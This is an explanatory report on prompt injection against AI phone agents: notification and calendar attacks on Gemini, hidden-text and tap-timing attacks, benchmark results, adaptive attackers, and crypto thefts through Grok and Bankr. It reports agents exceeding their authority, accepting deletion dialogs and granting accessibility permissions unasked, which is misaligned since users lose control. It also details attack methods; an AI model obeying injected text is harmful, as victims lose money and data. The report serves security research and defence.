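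### Messages that arrive as notifications

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, soon found a way around the new defences. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes this second study, which he did for the security company SafeBreach. Gemini on Android can read a user's notifications to her, including those from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and ordinary text messages. Anyone who could make a notification appear on her phone could therefore add text to the model's input, without her installing anything or opening a link. The attack began when she asked Gemini to read her notifications.

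In the simplest version of the attack, Gemini announced a message that nobody had sent. It could attribute the message to a real contact, even if the attacker didn't know the names of any of the victim's contacts. A driver who hears that her manager wants a document uploaded to a certain folder has little reason to doubt it, and she can't safely check the screen.

Gemini also opened windows, controlled boilers and lights, and started a Zoom call with video. For the Zoom demonstration, Yair used a local server in place of a real website. In two results that went beyond the calendar study, Gemini saved a false fact in its long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages. Because the memory belongs to the user's account, a false entry planted through her phone could also affect Gemini on her computer.

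Google's earlier changes had stopped the original technique, which Gemini refused every time Yair tried it. His new attacks worked because users could pass Gemini's consent check without knowing what they were agreeing to.

Yair reported the problem on 17 August 2025, less than eight weeks after Google had described its new defences. In the calendar study, Nassi and colleagues had predicted that a full set of defences would make such attacks unlikely, because an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation. Yair got past Google's defences by trial and error from the outside, which casts doubt on that prediction, although those defences were not identical to the set Nassi and colleagues had in mind.

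On 14 November, Google confirmed that an improved classifier had mitigated the attacks. Users can also stop Gemini from reading notifications. SafeBreach published the study the following June. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports no evidence that anyone used the notification technique in a real attack, but some victims may have believed a false message and so had nothing to report.

### Hostile apps on the phone

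Zhang and colleagues assumed that the victim had already installed a hostile app and was using an agent that ran on a computer attached to her phone. They designed seven attacks and tried each one 20 times on five open-source agents. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of them. The table shows what the app did, which Android permission it needed and what the researchers counted as a success.

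| What the hostile app did | Permission needed | What counted as success | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed text too faint for people to see | Drawing over other apps | The model read a harmless sentence | 5 of 5 |
| Put text where the physical display hides it | Drawing over other apps | The model recognised a command | 5 of 5 |
| Showed a fake login page | Accessibility service | The agent tried to log in there | 5 of 5 |
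| Altered the agent's screenshot | Shared storage | The model read added text or recognised an added icon | 4 of 5 |
| Intercepted text as the agent entered it | None | The app captured private details | 3 of 5 |
| Recorded text entered in other apps | Accessibility service | The app captured private details | 5 of 5 |
| Made the agent pass a command to its computer | Depends on how the text got in | A calculator program opened | 4 of 5 |

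Three of the seven tests measure whether the model reads or recognises something, not whether it completes a harmful task. They show that hidden text reaches the model, which is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. In a further comparison, six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read a faint sentence in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. But the sentence didn't ask them to do anything, so the result is little evidence of whether they would follow a faint instruction.

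The researchers completed one attack from start to finish. When a user asked AppAgent, one of the five agents, to send a WeChat message, the hostile app got the agent to run a command on the computer that controlled it. The command was harmless, but an attacker could have used the same access to take over the computer. Android's sandbox would not have helped, because the agent itself carried the attacker's text off the phone.

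In the attacks described by Zhang and colleagues, a hostile app needed permission to draw over other apps or to use shared storage before it could show the model hidden text. The only attack that needed no permission intercepted what the agent typed, which steals data but does not redirect the agent. These requirements are less alarming than the claim in their abstract that a hostile app can hijack an agent without any privileged permission.

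All five targets are research tools that require the phone's debugging interface, which most people never switch on. The study does not cover assistants built into the phone, such as Doubao.

### Text in the accessibility tree

An app can also supply text to Android's accessibility service without showing it on the screen, for example to describe a picture to a blind user. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tested whether an attacker could use this text to redirect an agent. They built an app that displayed harmless content but exposed a hidden instruction in the accessibility tree. They also injected text where a user could find it, including in notifications, web pages and calendar events.

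The researchers ran the tests on physical phones with two open-source agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, and two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In most attacks, the injected text told the agent to abandon its task, open the phone's settings and report the software's build number. They counted these attacks as successful only if the agent revealed the number. The table gives the attack success rates for four of the nine places they tested. Each rate is based on 20 trials for MobileRun and five for Mobile-Use.

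| Location of the injected text | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in an app's accessibility data | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |

Of the four routes in the table, only hidden text required a hostile app. Text on a web page succeeded about as often as hidden text, and sometimes more often, so hiding the text did little to make the agents obey it. Hiding it helps an attacker by keeping the user from noticing it.

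Attacks that fail partway can still be dangerous. Across all its tests, Mobile-Use with Qwen revealed the build number in 6 of 40 trials, but it took at least one step towards revealing it in 11. Such a step might have been enough if the attacker had wanted the agent to press a single button.

One attack succeeded in all 20 trials, but the attacker had to alter a guidance document that MobileRun uses for planning. An attacker who can change the agent's instructions has much more access than a stranger who can only send a message.

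The study covers only one family of Android devices. Each configuration had five trials, so one different outcome changes a rate by 20 percentage points. Settings pages and agent memory left over from earlier trials may also have influenced the results. Revealing a build number is harmless in itself, so the tests don't show that the same agents would send money or private messages.

Other researchers are testing injected text in a wider range of apps. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) is a benchmark of 142 risky tasks in 13 real Android apps, with the injected text placed in ordinary app content or tool results. *MobileProbe* (2026) includes attackers who only publish content in an app, as any legitimate user could. Its researchers can watch the target agent's whole run while they prepare an attack, so their results may overstate what a stranger without that information could achieve.

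### A screen that changes before the tap

An attacker can also redirect an agent without giving it any false or malicious text. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) exploited the delay between when an agent captures the screen and when it taps. In the agents they timed, this delay averaged between 4 and 15 seconds, most of which the model spent choosing an action. During this delay, a hostile app can bring a different app to the front. The agent's tap then lands on whatever is at that point on the screen, because Android does not check which app the agent meant to touch.

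The hostile app needed none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as access to contacts or text messages, because the attacker used the agent's existing power to operate other apps. The attack begins when the user asks the agent to do something in the hostile app, which might otherwise be an ordinary note-taking app.

Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents on 15 tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app and making an online purchase. Redirecting a single tap worked in every trial. Each agent completed at least ten of the tasks, and two completed all of them. Four malware scanners did not identify the attack app as malicious, although two flagged some of its behaviour as potentially risky. The researchers did not submit it to an app store, so they don't know whether a store's reviewers would have caught it.

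Confirmation dialogs stopped some of these attacks. These dialogs are meant to make a person stop and think, but here the agents answered them for the user. When a request to delete files appeared without explanation, the agents accepted it in 1 of 60 trials. When the hostile app first gave them a plausible reason for the deletion, they accepted it in 34 of 60. In their introduction, the researchers describe this as an increase from 0% to 100%, which is true of only one of the six agents.

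Agents also often finished turning on the accessibility service, one of Android's strongest permissions, for the hostile app without being told to, apparently because they assumed the app needed it. Android leaves this decision to the user, but an agent that can press the user's buttons removes that protection.

Some precautions made the attack easier. When Qian and colleagues restricted an agent to certain apps, it treated the unexpected app as an error and went straight back to the hostile one, which could then try again. Making the model think longer before it acts also gives the attacker more time. A safety check that adds a few seconds before each tap could do the same, unless the agent looks at the screen again after the check.

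The delay can cause errors even without an attacker. If a phone call comes in just before the agent taps "send", the tap may answer the call instead.

### Why the user does not notice

In all these attacks, the agent and its user get different information from the phone. The user sees only the lit part of the display and can't make out very faint marks. The agent may receive the full screenshot, including areas under the rounded corners or the camera, and accessibility text that never appears on the display. The agent also acts on a screenshot that is several seconds old, so it may tap after a new app has appeared, whereas a person would usually notice the app and stop.

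Users can also miss text in plain view. Anyone who opened the calendar could have read the invitation's strange title, but people ask Gemini about their day so that they don't have to open it. Users who delegate more of their reading to an agent are less likely to see the text that redirects it.

Giving the agent screenshots of what the user sees does not reliably solve the problem. Deivasigamani and colleagues tested MobileRun with and without screenshots, which could in principle have shown it that some of the accessibility text was not on the screen. With Gemma, screenshots lowered the average attack success rate from 89% to 62% when planning was separate, but the rate rose slightly, from 85% to 90%, when it was not. The agent had no rule to put less trust in text that appeared in only one of the two views.

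Removing the difference between the two views would therefore make attacks easier to notice, but the model could still mistake visible text for an instruction. The attack that Qian and colleagues describe needs a separate remedy because the model correctly understands the screen it was shown, but its tap arrives too late.

### Proposed fixes and developers' responses

Some of the flaws Zhang and colleagues found are ordinary programming mistakes with known fixes. Four of the five agents saved each screenshot where other apps could alter it before the computer collected it. The fifth, MobA, sent the image straight to the computer, and the screenshot attack did not work against it. Open-AutoGLM resisted the attack on the host computer because it encoded text before passing it on. Other developers could copy both measures without changing the model.

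Hidden text is harder to counter. Zhang and colleagues suggest increasing screenshot contrast to expose faint writing, but they expect this to catch only some attacks. An agent could also blank out the corners of the image, which they regard as a workaround. To defeat fake login pages, Android would need to give agents a reliable way to tell which app drew a window. They also warn that the agent may never ask for the user's approval if the model has to recognise the danger from a screen the attacker has altered.

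Deivasigamani and colleagues want agents to record where each piece of text came from and whether the user could see it. Software would then compare the agent's next action with the original request. For example, an agent summarising a web page would need permission to open the phone's settings. The researchers have not tested these defences on their benchmark.

Nassi and colleagues propose running a request twice, once with the outside data and once without it, and asking the user to confirm if the agent's actions differ. This would catch a calendar event whose text makes the agent open a window. It would also interrupt many legitimate tasks, such as adding the ingredients from an email to a shopping list.

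Qian and colleagues call for new defences against redirected taps but do not test any. An agent could check which app is in front immediately before it taps, which would cut the time in which another app could take its place from seconds to a fraction of a second. Android could eliminate that gap by letting an agent specify which app a tap is for and discarding the tap if a different app is in front.

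Google had a programme for receiving reports about Gemini and changed the product after both studies. The makers of open-source agents were harder to reach. Zhang and colleagues contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, but the projects did not clearly fall within those companies' security programmes. The projects' pages also offered no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers used public contacts and outside reporting services. They had no fixes to report when they submitted the paper.

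### Testing the assistants people use

The Gemini studies show that a stranger could redirect a widely used assistant by sending a message. They don't show how often this would work today, because Google has changed its defences and neither study gives a success rate. There is less evidence about other shipped assistants. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes an attack on a Doubao phone that used sound instead of text. While the user spoke to the assistant in a noisy office, a barely perceptible command made the phone send her live location to the attacker. This confirms that shipped assistants can be vulnerable as well as research agents, but it is a single case study by the people who devised the attack.

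Independent testers could settle much of the question by comparing Gemini, Doubao and other assistants with default settings and an attacker who could only send messages and invitations. They would count the harmful actions each assistant completed, and separately record cases where the model only repeated the injected text or started to follow it. They would then repeat the tests with a hostile app installed to measure how much it adds to the risk.

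Such tests need many attempts when attacks rarely succeed. If none of 3,000 representative attempts succeeded, testers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. The attackers would also have to keep revising their text, as Yair did.

Laboratory tests can't show how many people attackers target. Google is well placed to find out for Gemini because its classifiers look for injected text in real messages and invitations. It could publish how many attempts they detect each month and how many people use the feature. The count of attempts would leave out any attacks the classifiers missed, so Google would also need to investigate actions that users say they never requested and report how many were hijacks.

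## Whether newer models are harder to hijack

Newer models tend to resist known attacks better than older ones, in some tests far better. The evidence is less encouraging when an attacker can study a particular model and revise the attack until it works. Most of the phone tests also cover models that their developers have since replaced. Users could gradually rely less on permissions and approvals if each generation of models were much harder to hijack than the last.

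### How an injection benchmark works

For *MobileWorldSafety*, published in August 2026, a team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory adapted ordinary tasks that phone agents can already do, such as replying to an email, from an existing benchmark. The team kept the user's request and the agent's standing instructions the same, but planted hostile text in messages, web pages, social media posts, stored files or tool results that the agent would come across. For each of the 142 tasks, which covered 13 Android apps, the team specified in advance what would count as harm, such as an email going to the attacker's address.

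After each run, a program checked the final state of the simulated phone for that harm. If the result was unclear, a language model read the agent's log and judged the run. People who judged 76 of these unclear runs themselves agreed with the model on 92.1% of them. The team sorted the runs into five outcomes:

- The agent carried out the whole attack.
- It carried out part of the attack.
- It resisted the attack and finished the user's task.
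- It resisted the attack but did not finish the task, which the team calls stalling.
- It never reached the hostile text, because it got lost or made another mistake on the way.

The first two outcomes count as successful attacks, and the last drops out of the calculation:

attack success rate = (whole attacks + partial attacks) / (all runs − runs that never reached the text)

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives (76 + 11) / (142 − 12), or 66.9%. The last column of the table shows the same attacks as a share of all 142 runs.

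| Model | Never reached the text | Whole attacks | Partial attacks | Published attack success rate | Share of all 142 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 76 | 11 | 66.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 59 | 5 | 51.6% | 45.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 46 | 12 | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 40 | 17 | 47.5% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 39 | 8 | 44.3% | 33.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 29 | 7 | 40.4% | 25.4% |

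The choice of runs can change a score a lot. Counting only whole attacks and dividing by all 142 runs would have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 47.5% to 28.2%, with no change in the agent's behavior. With about 120 runs per agent, a rate could also easily be nine percentage points too high or too low by chance, so the small differences between Qwen, Kimi and Claude mean little.

Success rates in public competitions also depend on what is counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Participants could watch an attempt and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harm and its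 final reply to the user did not reveal it.

### Why weak agents can look safe

MAI-UI-8B, a small model trained to operate phone screens, had the lowest attack success rate of the six agents in *MobileWorldSafety*. It also failed to reach the hostile text in 53 of its 142 runs. An agent that can't find an email can't follow the instructions in it, but it also can't answer the email for its user.

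Leaving out those 53 runs removes the most obvious distortion. The comparison is still uneven because a weak agent probably reaches the text mostly in easier tasks, while a strong agent also reaches it in harder ones. Researchers could correct for this by comparing agents only on tasks where all of them reached the text.

Results from three versions of Gemini 3 suggest that a more capable agent can be easier to hijack. The attack success rate was 51.2% for Gemini 3 Flash when it chose actions directly, 57.9% when it first reasoned through intermediate steps, and 66.9% for the stronger Gemini 3 Pro. When Flash reasoned first, the number of complete attacks barely changed, from 58 to 57, but partial attacks rose from 4 to 16 and stalled runs fell from 12 to 5. The reasoning version seems to have kept going where the simpler one gave up, sometimes toward the attacker's goal. The difference between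 the two Flash versions is small enough to be partly chance.

A hijacked agent can look more reliable than an unattacked one. In *DIBench*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on choosing one item from several, such as the cheapest product in a list, with and without injected text on the screen. One agent, AppAgent running on Qwen2.5-VL, chose an item in 42.0% of clean runs and in 72.4% of runs with the strongest combination of injected text. In 45.8% of the attacked runs, it picked the attacker's item but picked a different item, or none, in the matching clean run.

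The injected text made agents spend less time searching and filtering, so they chose a product more often. As a result, the share of all runs that ended in an acceptable choice rose from 28.4% to 46.9%. Among the runs in which the agent chose something, the acceptable share fell slightly, from about 68% to 65%. It stayed that high partly because the attacker's item can be acceptable, especially when the user has asked only for something suitable. A test that counted finished tasks, or even acceptable choices, would have shown an improvement. The user would see a completed order and have little reason to suspect that the attacker had chosen the product.

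### What a safety instruction adds

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to trust what it reads. *MobileWorldSafety* added such an instruction for two models and repeated the tests.

| Model | Safety instruction | Attack success rate | Resisted and finished | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | No | 51.6% | 58 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 37.0% | 60 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 57.9% | 48 | 5 |
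| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 41.5% | 53 | 19 |

The instruction prevented many attacks but mostly replaced them with unfinished tasks. Attacks on Qwen succeeded 17 fewer times, but it stalled 18 more times and safely finished only two more tasks. This is still a gain, because most users would rather have an unanswered email than a leaked file, but it does not show that the model became much better at separating the user's request from the attacker's text.

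When the team added a scanner for injected text and a check before risky actions to the instruction, the attack success rate against Qwen fell only slightly further, from 37.0% to 35.7%, and stalled runs rose to 24. The scanner caught text that openly gave the agent orders well, but many of the planted texts looked like normal content for the app. A lab's own classifiers might do better than this general-purpose scanner.

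Looking for text that seems fake would not solve the problem either. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed injected text in 1,111 screenshots from ten popular apps and asked five models to choose the next action. The attacks succeeded in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases, but how realistic the text looked had almost no correlation with whether it worked (−0.03). The models were older or fairly small, and each test covered a single action. The attacker's goal affected the success rate more than the choice of model did, so one laboratory's model can look safer than another's only because it was tested on goals that are harder for an attacker to achieve.

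### Older and newer models on the same test

Comparisons within one test are more informative than comparisons between tests. Each row of the table compares an older model with a newer one from the same developer, both running on the same agent software.

| What the attacker used | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly pop-ups and fake text messages | GPT-4o: 54.9% | GPT-5: 16.4% |
| The same | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 55.1% | Claude Sonnet 4 preview: 50.0% |
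| Text steering a choice, in AppAgent | Qwen2.5-VL: 45.8% | Qwen3-VL: 43.7% |
| Text steering a choice, in Mobile-Agent-V3 | Qwen2.5-VL: 35.3% | Qwen3-VL: 52.2% |
| Text in files the agent uses as memory | GPT-5.2: 22.5% | GPT-5.5: 41.6% |

The first two rows come from *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) and are the best support from phone tests for the view that training will make agents safer. GPT-5 completed 56.4% of the tasks, compared with 34.6% for GPT-4o, and the attack rates exclude runs in which an agent failed through its own mistakes, so GPT-5 was not safe merely because it did less. But a preview of the chat version of GPT-5 had an attack rate of 41.7%, so two models with nearly the same name differed more than some generations do.

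In 75 of Chen and colleagues' 110 cases, a pop-up or message appeared while the agent was working. In most of the others, the user asked for something harmful, and in the rest the agent could mishandle private data already on the phone. Part of GPT-5's advantage may therefore come from refusing users' harmful requests rather than from resisting pop-ups and messages.

The remaining rows are less favourable to newer models. The figures from Hu and colleagues are the highest rates among five kinds of injected text. Qwen3-VL did slightly better than its predecessor in two agent designs and much worse in the other two, so the surrounding software can matter more than the model's age. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested text planted in files that agents consult in later sessions, and the attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against GPT-5.2. Each model's average covers 12 combinations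 of attack and goal, with only ten trials per combination, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 was hijacked in 0.5% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%, although both were leading models. Across all 13 models, ability and resistance were only weakly related. Resistance seems to improve when developers specifically train for it, and users can't assume that a more capable model has had that training.

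### Attacks that change when they fail

All the phone tests described so far use text prepared in advance. Such a static test is easy to repeat and exposes every model to the same attacks, but developers can train against those attacks once they know them. An adaptive attacker watches how the agent responds, changes the text and tries again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined twelve defences whose creators had mostly tested them against static attacks. When attackers used a language model to keep producing new versions of their text, success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%. The title refers to the attackers' basic advantage, which is that they can study a defence after its release and keep trying for as long as they like.

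Later work tested the models themselves. Other researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error, and it succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The human competition followed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from that competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is progress, but attacks carried over from one model to another are static, because they aren't adapted to the new target.

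In *Mobile Probe* (November 2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on phone agents. They built 83 attack cases in 12 apps and tested three agents, two of which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 44 cases, the hostile text appeared in ordinary content such as a message, and in the other 39, an app displayed a false dialog box. All the methods attacked each agent at the same points in its tasks, so differences in their success rates come from how the attackers produced their text. The table shows the success rates for two of the agents.

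| How the attacker produced the text | Revision after failure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused templates from earlier benchmarks | None | 6.8% | 34.5% |
| Asked a language model once | None | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| Genesis, an earlier automated method | Up to 15 attempts | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| PAIR, another earlier automated method | Up to 15 attempts | 56.6% | 77.5% |
| MobileProbe | Up to 15 attempts | 85.1% | 85.1% |

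A reused template is often unrelated to what the agent is doing, so the agent ignores it. MobileProbe fits the text to the app and the user's task, discards unconvincing drafts, and revises the rest based on how the agent responded. Without the revisions, its success rate against Gemini was 28.5%.

Some of the gap comes from MobileProbe having more attempts. If an attack had an independent 6.8% chance each time, it would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 65% of the time. Repeating the same template would achieve less, because an agent that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again. PAIR and Genesis also had 15 attempts, so they are still a fairer comparison than the templates. MobileProbe beat both, but by a much smaller margin.

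The static test also gave a misleading ranking. Its reused templates made Gemini look about five times as safe as GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on a phone, but MobileProbe's attacks showed no difference between them. A buyer who saw only the static result would think the larger model had largely solved the problem.

### What the attacker had in the laboratory

An ordinary criminal would not have all of MobileProbe's advantages. Jin and colleagues could run the target agent on the user's exact task beforehand, see every screen it visited and read its stated reasoning. They fully controlled the simulated phone, and used that control to place text and check the results. They could also retry after each failure without a suspicious user or a company's security team intervening.

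The finished attack needed none of this access, because it was only text or a dialog box that an outsider could plausibly show the agent. A criminal might prepare it on his own phone with the same assistant. He would still have to guess what the victim would ask for, which is easier for common requests, such as summarising new messages.

The 85.1% figure is the share of cases in which the search found an attack that worked, not the chance that a single message will hijack a phone. For the false dialog boxes, an attack counted as successful if the agent pressed the button to accept, even if nothing harmful followed. In about a third of the 83 cases, the attacker aimed to stop the agent from finishing the user's task. The agent running on Gemini alone failed 45.4% of tasks without any attack, so some of these apparent successes may have been ordinary failures, especially when the attacker had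 several attempts. But the success rate was higher for attacks meant to steal information (88.9%) or make unauthorised changes (91.7%), so ordinary failures can't explain the overall result.

Users may also be less likely to notice when a more capable agent has been hijacked, because it can serve the attacker and still finish the user's task. Jin and colleagues looked at attacks with those two goals on tasks the agent could normally do. Gemini still finished the user's task in 68.1% of successful attacks, compared with 46.4% for GUI-Owl.

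### Why a low success rate still matters

Suppose a future model is hijacked by only 1% of injected texts. If Helen's agent encountered 100 of them, and each attempt was independent, the probability of at least one hijack would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a rate of 0.1%, it would be about 10%. Most emails and articles contain no injected text, so her agent might take years to encounter 100. A company whose agents read messages from the public all day could do so much sooner.

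Copies of the same model share its weaknesses, so real exposures are not independent. In an extreme case, 1% of texts would hijack the model every time and the other 99% never would. If Helen's agent then read one text 100 times, her risk would be 1%, not 63%. If 100 customers' agents each read that text once, there would be a 99% chance that no agent was hijacked and a 1% chance that all 100 were. The average would still be one hijack, but the losses would come all at once, which a broker could find much harder to deal with than an occasional complaint.

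A criminal who finds an attack text that works will reuse it, so his success rate can be far above a benchmark's average. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants had not run out of ideas when it ended. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so their success rates probably exceed what most criminals would achieve on a first attempt. A model update can make attacks more or less likely to succeed against every user on the same day.

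### What the laboratories can answer

The laboratories can reply that these results describe old models without their usual protections. None of the phone benchmarks above includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, whose developers report much lower attack success rates in their own tests. *MobileWorldSafety* measured its main results without a safety instruction, and a commercial assistant might ask the user before sending a file. Hu and colleagues say they tested open research agents, not the assistants that phone makers sell.

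Tests that deliver injected text only through tool results may make agents look safer than they would be on a phone. In *MobileWorldSafety*, hostile text was least effective in tool results for all six agents. Emails and text messages worked much better against the general-purpose models, perhaps because these models treat messages addressed to the user as needing a response. A model that scores very well at resisting text in tool results could therefore do worse when it reads someone's inbox.

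Google DeepMind's researchers do not regard the problem as solved. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an agent was using tools for one task, such as booking a tutoring session, and an attacker wanted it to call an unrelated tool, such as one that records health readings. They chose harmless actions so that a model could not pass merely by recognising a dangerous one. Teams of AI agents wrote the injected text, shared notes and improved on one another's best attempts.

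This method still found successful attacks on models that resist the competition's attacks. The researchers switched off the filters that Google normally runs outside the model, so the result does not show how often the complete product would fail. Leading openly available models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, showed little resistance despite their high scores on tests of ability. Agent developers can use these models without relying on a laboratory's servers, but they then have to supply any filters themselves.

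More capable models also wrote more effective attacks against every model tested. Progress in AI therefore helps attackers as well as defenders, and a model that can resist attacks written by last year's models may not resist newer ones. The laboratories have one advantage, because they can add the same kind of search to their red-teaming before release.

### What would settle the trend

Researchers could put several generations of one company's models into the same phone agent and give them the same tasks and attacker goals. They would test each model against old attacks and then against an adaptive attacker with a fixed number of attempts. They would also need to report, with and without the company's filters, how many tasks each agent finished when it wasn't attacked and how many runs never reached the injected text.

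Testing every generation of models against the same attacker would show whether the models had improved. Testing each generation against an attacker that used the best model available at the time of release would show whether they were improving faster than the attacks. If the second attacker's success rate kept falling over several generations, and the agents remained as useful, the laboratories would have strong evidence that training can solve most of the problem. If only the first attacker's success rate fell, developers would still need to limit what a hijacked agent can do, even if it ran on the newest model.

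## How hijacked agents have moved money

At least one thief has taken money by misleading an AI agent. In early May 2026, the thief used a public post on X to get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to pass a payment order to Bankr, an agent that trades crypto for its users. Bankr sent the thief tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000. Press reports often describe a second theft from Bankr later that month as the same kind of attack, on poor evidence. Security firms have also found attempts with no confirmed victims, and researchers have misled trading agents in simulations.

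### The transfer through Grok

Bankr's agent carries out instructions written in plain language, such as a request to swap one token for another. Users can give these instructions in public posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a crypto wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Nobody at xAI managed Grok's wallet. According to Bankr, whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, so a public reply from Grok's account could instruct the agent to spend the money in Grok's wallet.

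CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which widened its power to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained a payment instruction in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and published the result as a reply that tagged Bankr's bot.
4. Bankr's agent treated the reply as a valid order and sent three billion DRB, a little-known token, to the attacker's address.

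The blockchain records the transfer, and Bankr itself reported it on 4 May. The earlier steps are less certain because the attacker's message has disappeared from X. CryptoSlate reports that the membership token was already in the wallet, but BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent it as a gift. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger could increase an agent's permissions by sending it a token.

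The blockchain security firm SlowMist valued the tokens at $174,570, according to CryptoRank's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. The attacker quickly sold them but later returned 80% to 88% of the money in other cryptocurrencies, keeping between $21,000 and $35,000 by SlowMist's valuation. SlowMist describes the amount he kept as an unofficial bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. A group representing DRB's holders calls it theft and says he offered to return the money only after they had identified him.

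Grok may have done nothing unusual. People often ask chatbots to decode or translate text, and a model that would refuse to make a payment might still translate a sentence about one. Bankr made the serious mistake by letting its software turn Grok's words directly into a transfer. The software could confirm that the reply came from Grok's account, but it didn't check whether anyone entitled to spend the money wanted the payment. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the few attacks that got past CaMeL also worked because one agent treated text passed on by another as an order from its user.

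Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent ignored Grok's replies so that one language model could not inject text into another. The team left this protection out when it rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed users to optional controls, including a switch that stops the agent from acting on replies on X. Those controls would probably not have protected Grok's wallet, because it had no human owner to switch them on.

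### The 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to repay all losses, but did not explain how the attacker got in. The Merkle (2026) puts the losses at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed the total, and that some users claimed to have lost as much as $150,000 from one wallet. If one wallet did lose $150,000, a total of $170,000 would mean the other 13 lost only about $1,500 each on average, so the true total may be higher.

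The $440,000 figure in some reports is the amount of crypto in three addresses that Yu Xian, SlowMist's founder, linked to the attacker. The addresses could also have held money from other sources, so the figure does not measure what Bankr's users lost.

The usual explanation is that the attacker again exploited Bankr's trust in Grok. The Merkle attributes this explanation to Yu, but Yu's post, which the article reproduces, credits it to a reply from Bankr's bot. Yu adds that the attack seems to have been aimed at Grok and Bankr. The bot is a language model, and nothing in its reply shows that it had access to the company's investigation. It could have been repeating what people had written about the first theft. The Merkle also describes a command hidden in Morse code, which other reports mention only for the first theft.

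The first method does not easily explain the second theft. Grok's reply could move money from Grok's wallet because that wallet belonged to Grok's X account. Emptying 14 wallets would have required authority over 14 accounts, unless Bankr had another flaw. Bankr had also blocked Grok's account between the two thefts.

Some evidence suggests that the attacker stole the wallets' private keys instead. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a firm that checks crypto software, lists Bankr among companies that lost money to compromised keys. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, found no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on a clean device and check their computers and phones for malware. That advice fits a stolen key, but a company might also give it as a precaution before it knows the cause. The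 newsletter does not include evidence for its claim, so it is still unconfirmed whether the attacker carried out the theft by hijacking an agent.

### Websites that ask agents for small payments

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a mid-2026 report from the security company Zscaler, describes a network of websites that try to charge agents small fees. One site poses as documentation for software that programmers might need. Its owner filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error would be likely to find it. The owner also used text that people can't see to tell the agent that it must buy a $3 licence to fix the error. The agent can pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, worth a few dollars, and the site then produces a fake licence key.

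The trick depends on the agent treating a website's claim as a legitimate step in its task. An agent fixing a program may well need to buy something, so a small fee does not look out of place. The same person's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had ten projects linking to similar websites, including some offering market analysis or help with copyright disputes.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and sent it to the site with each of 26 models. The test used no real money. Four models (about 15%) paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That share does not measure how likely an agent in ordinary use is to pay, because Zscaler did not choose models in proportion to their use and deliberately gave the agent no spending limit. Zscaler also does not say how often it ran each model, so a model that refused might have paid on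 another attempt.

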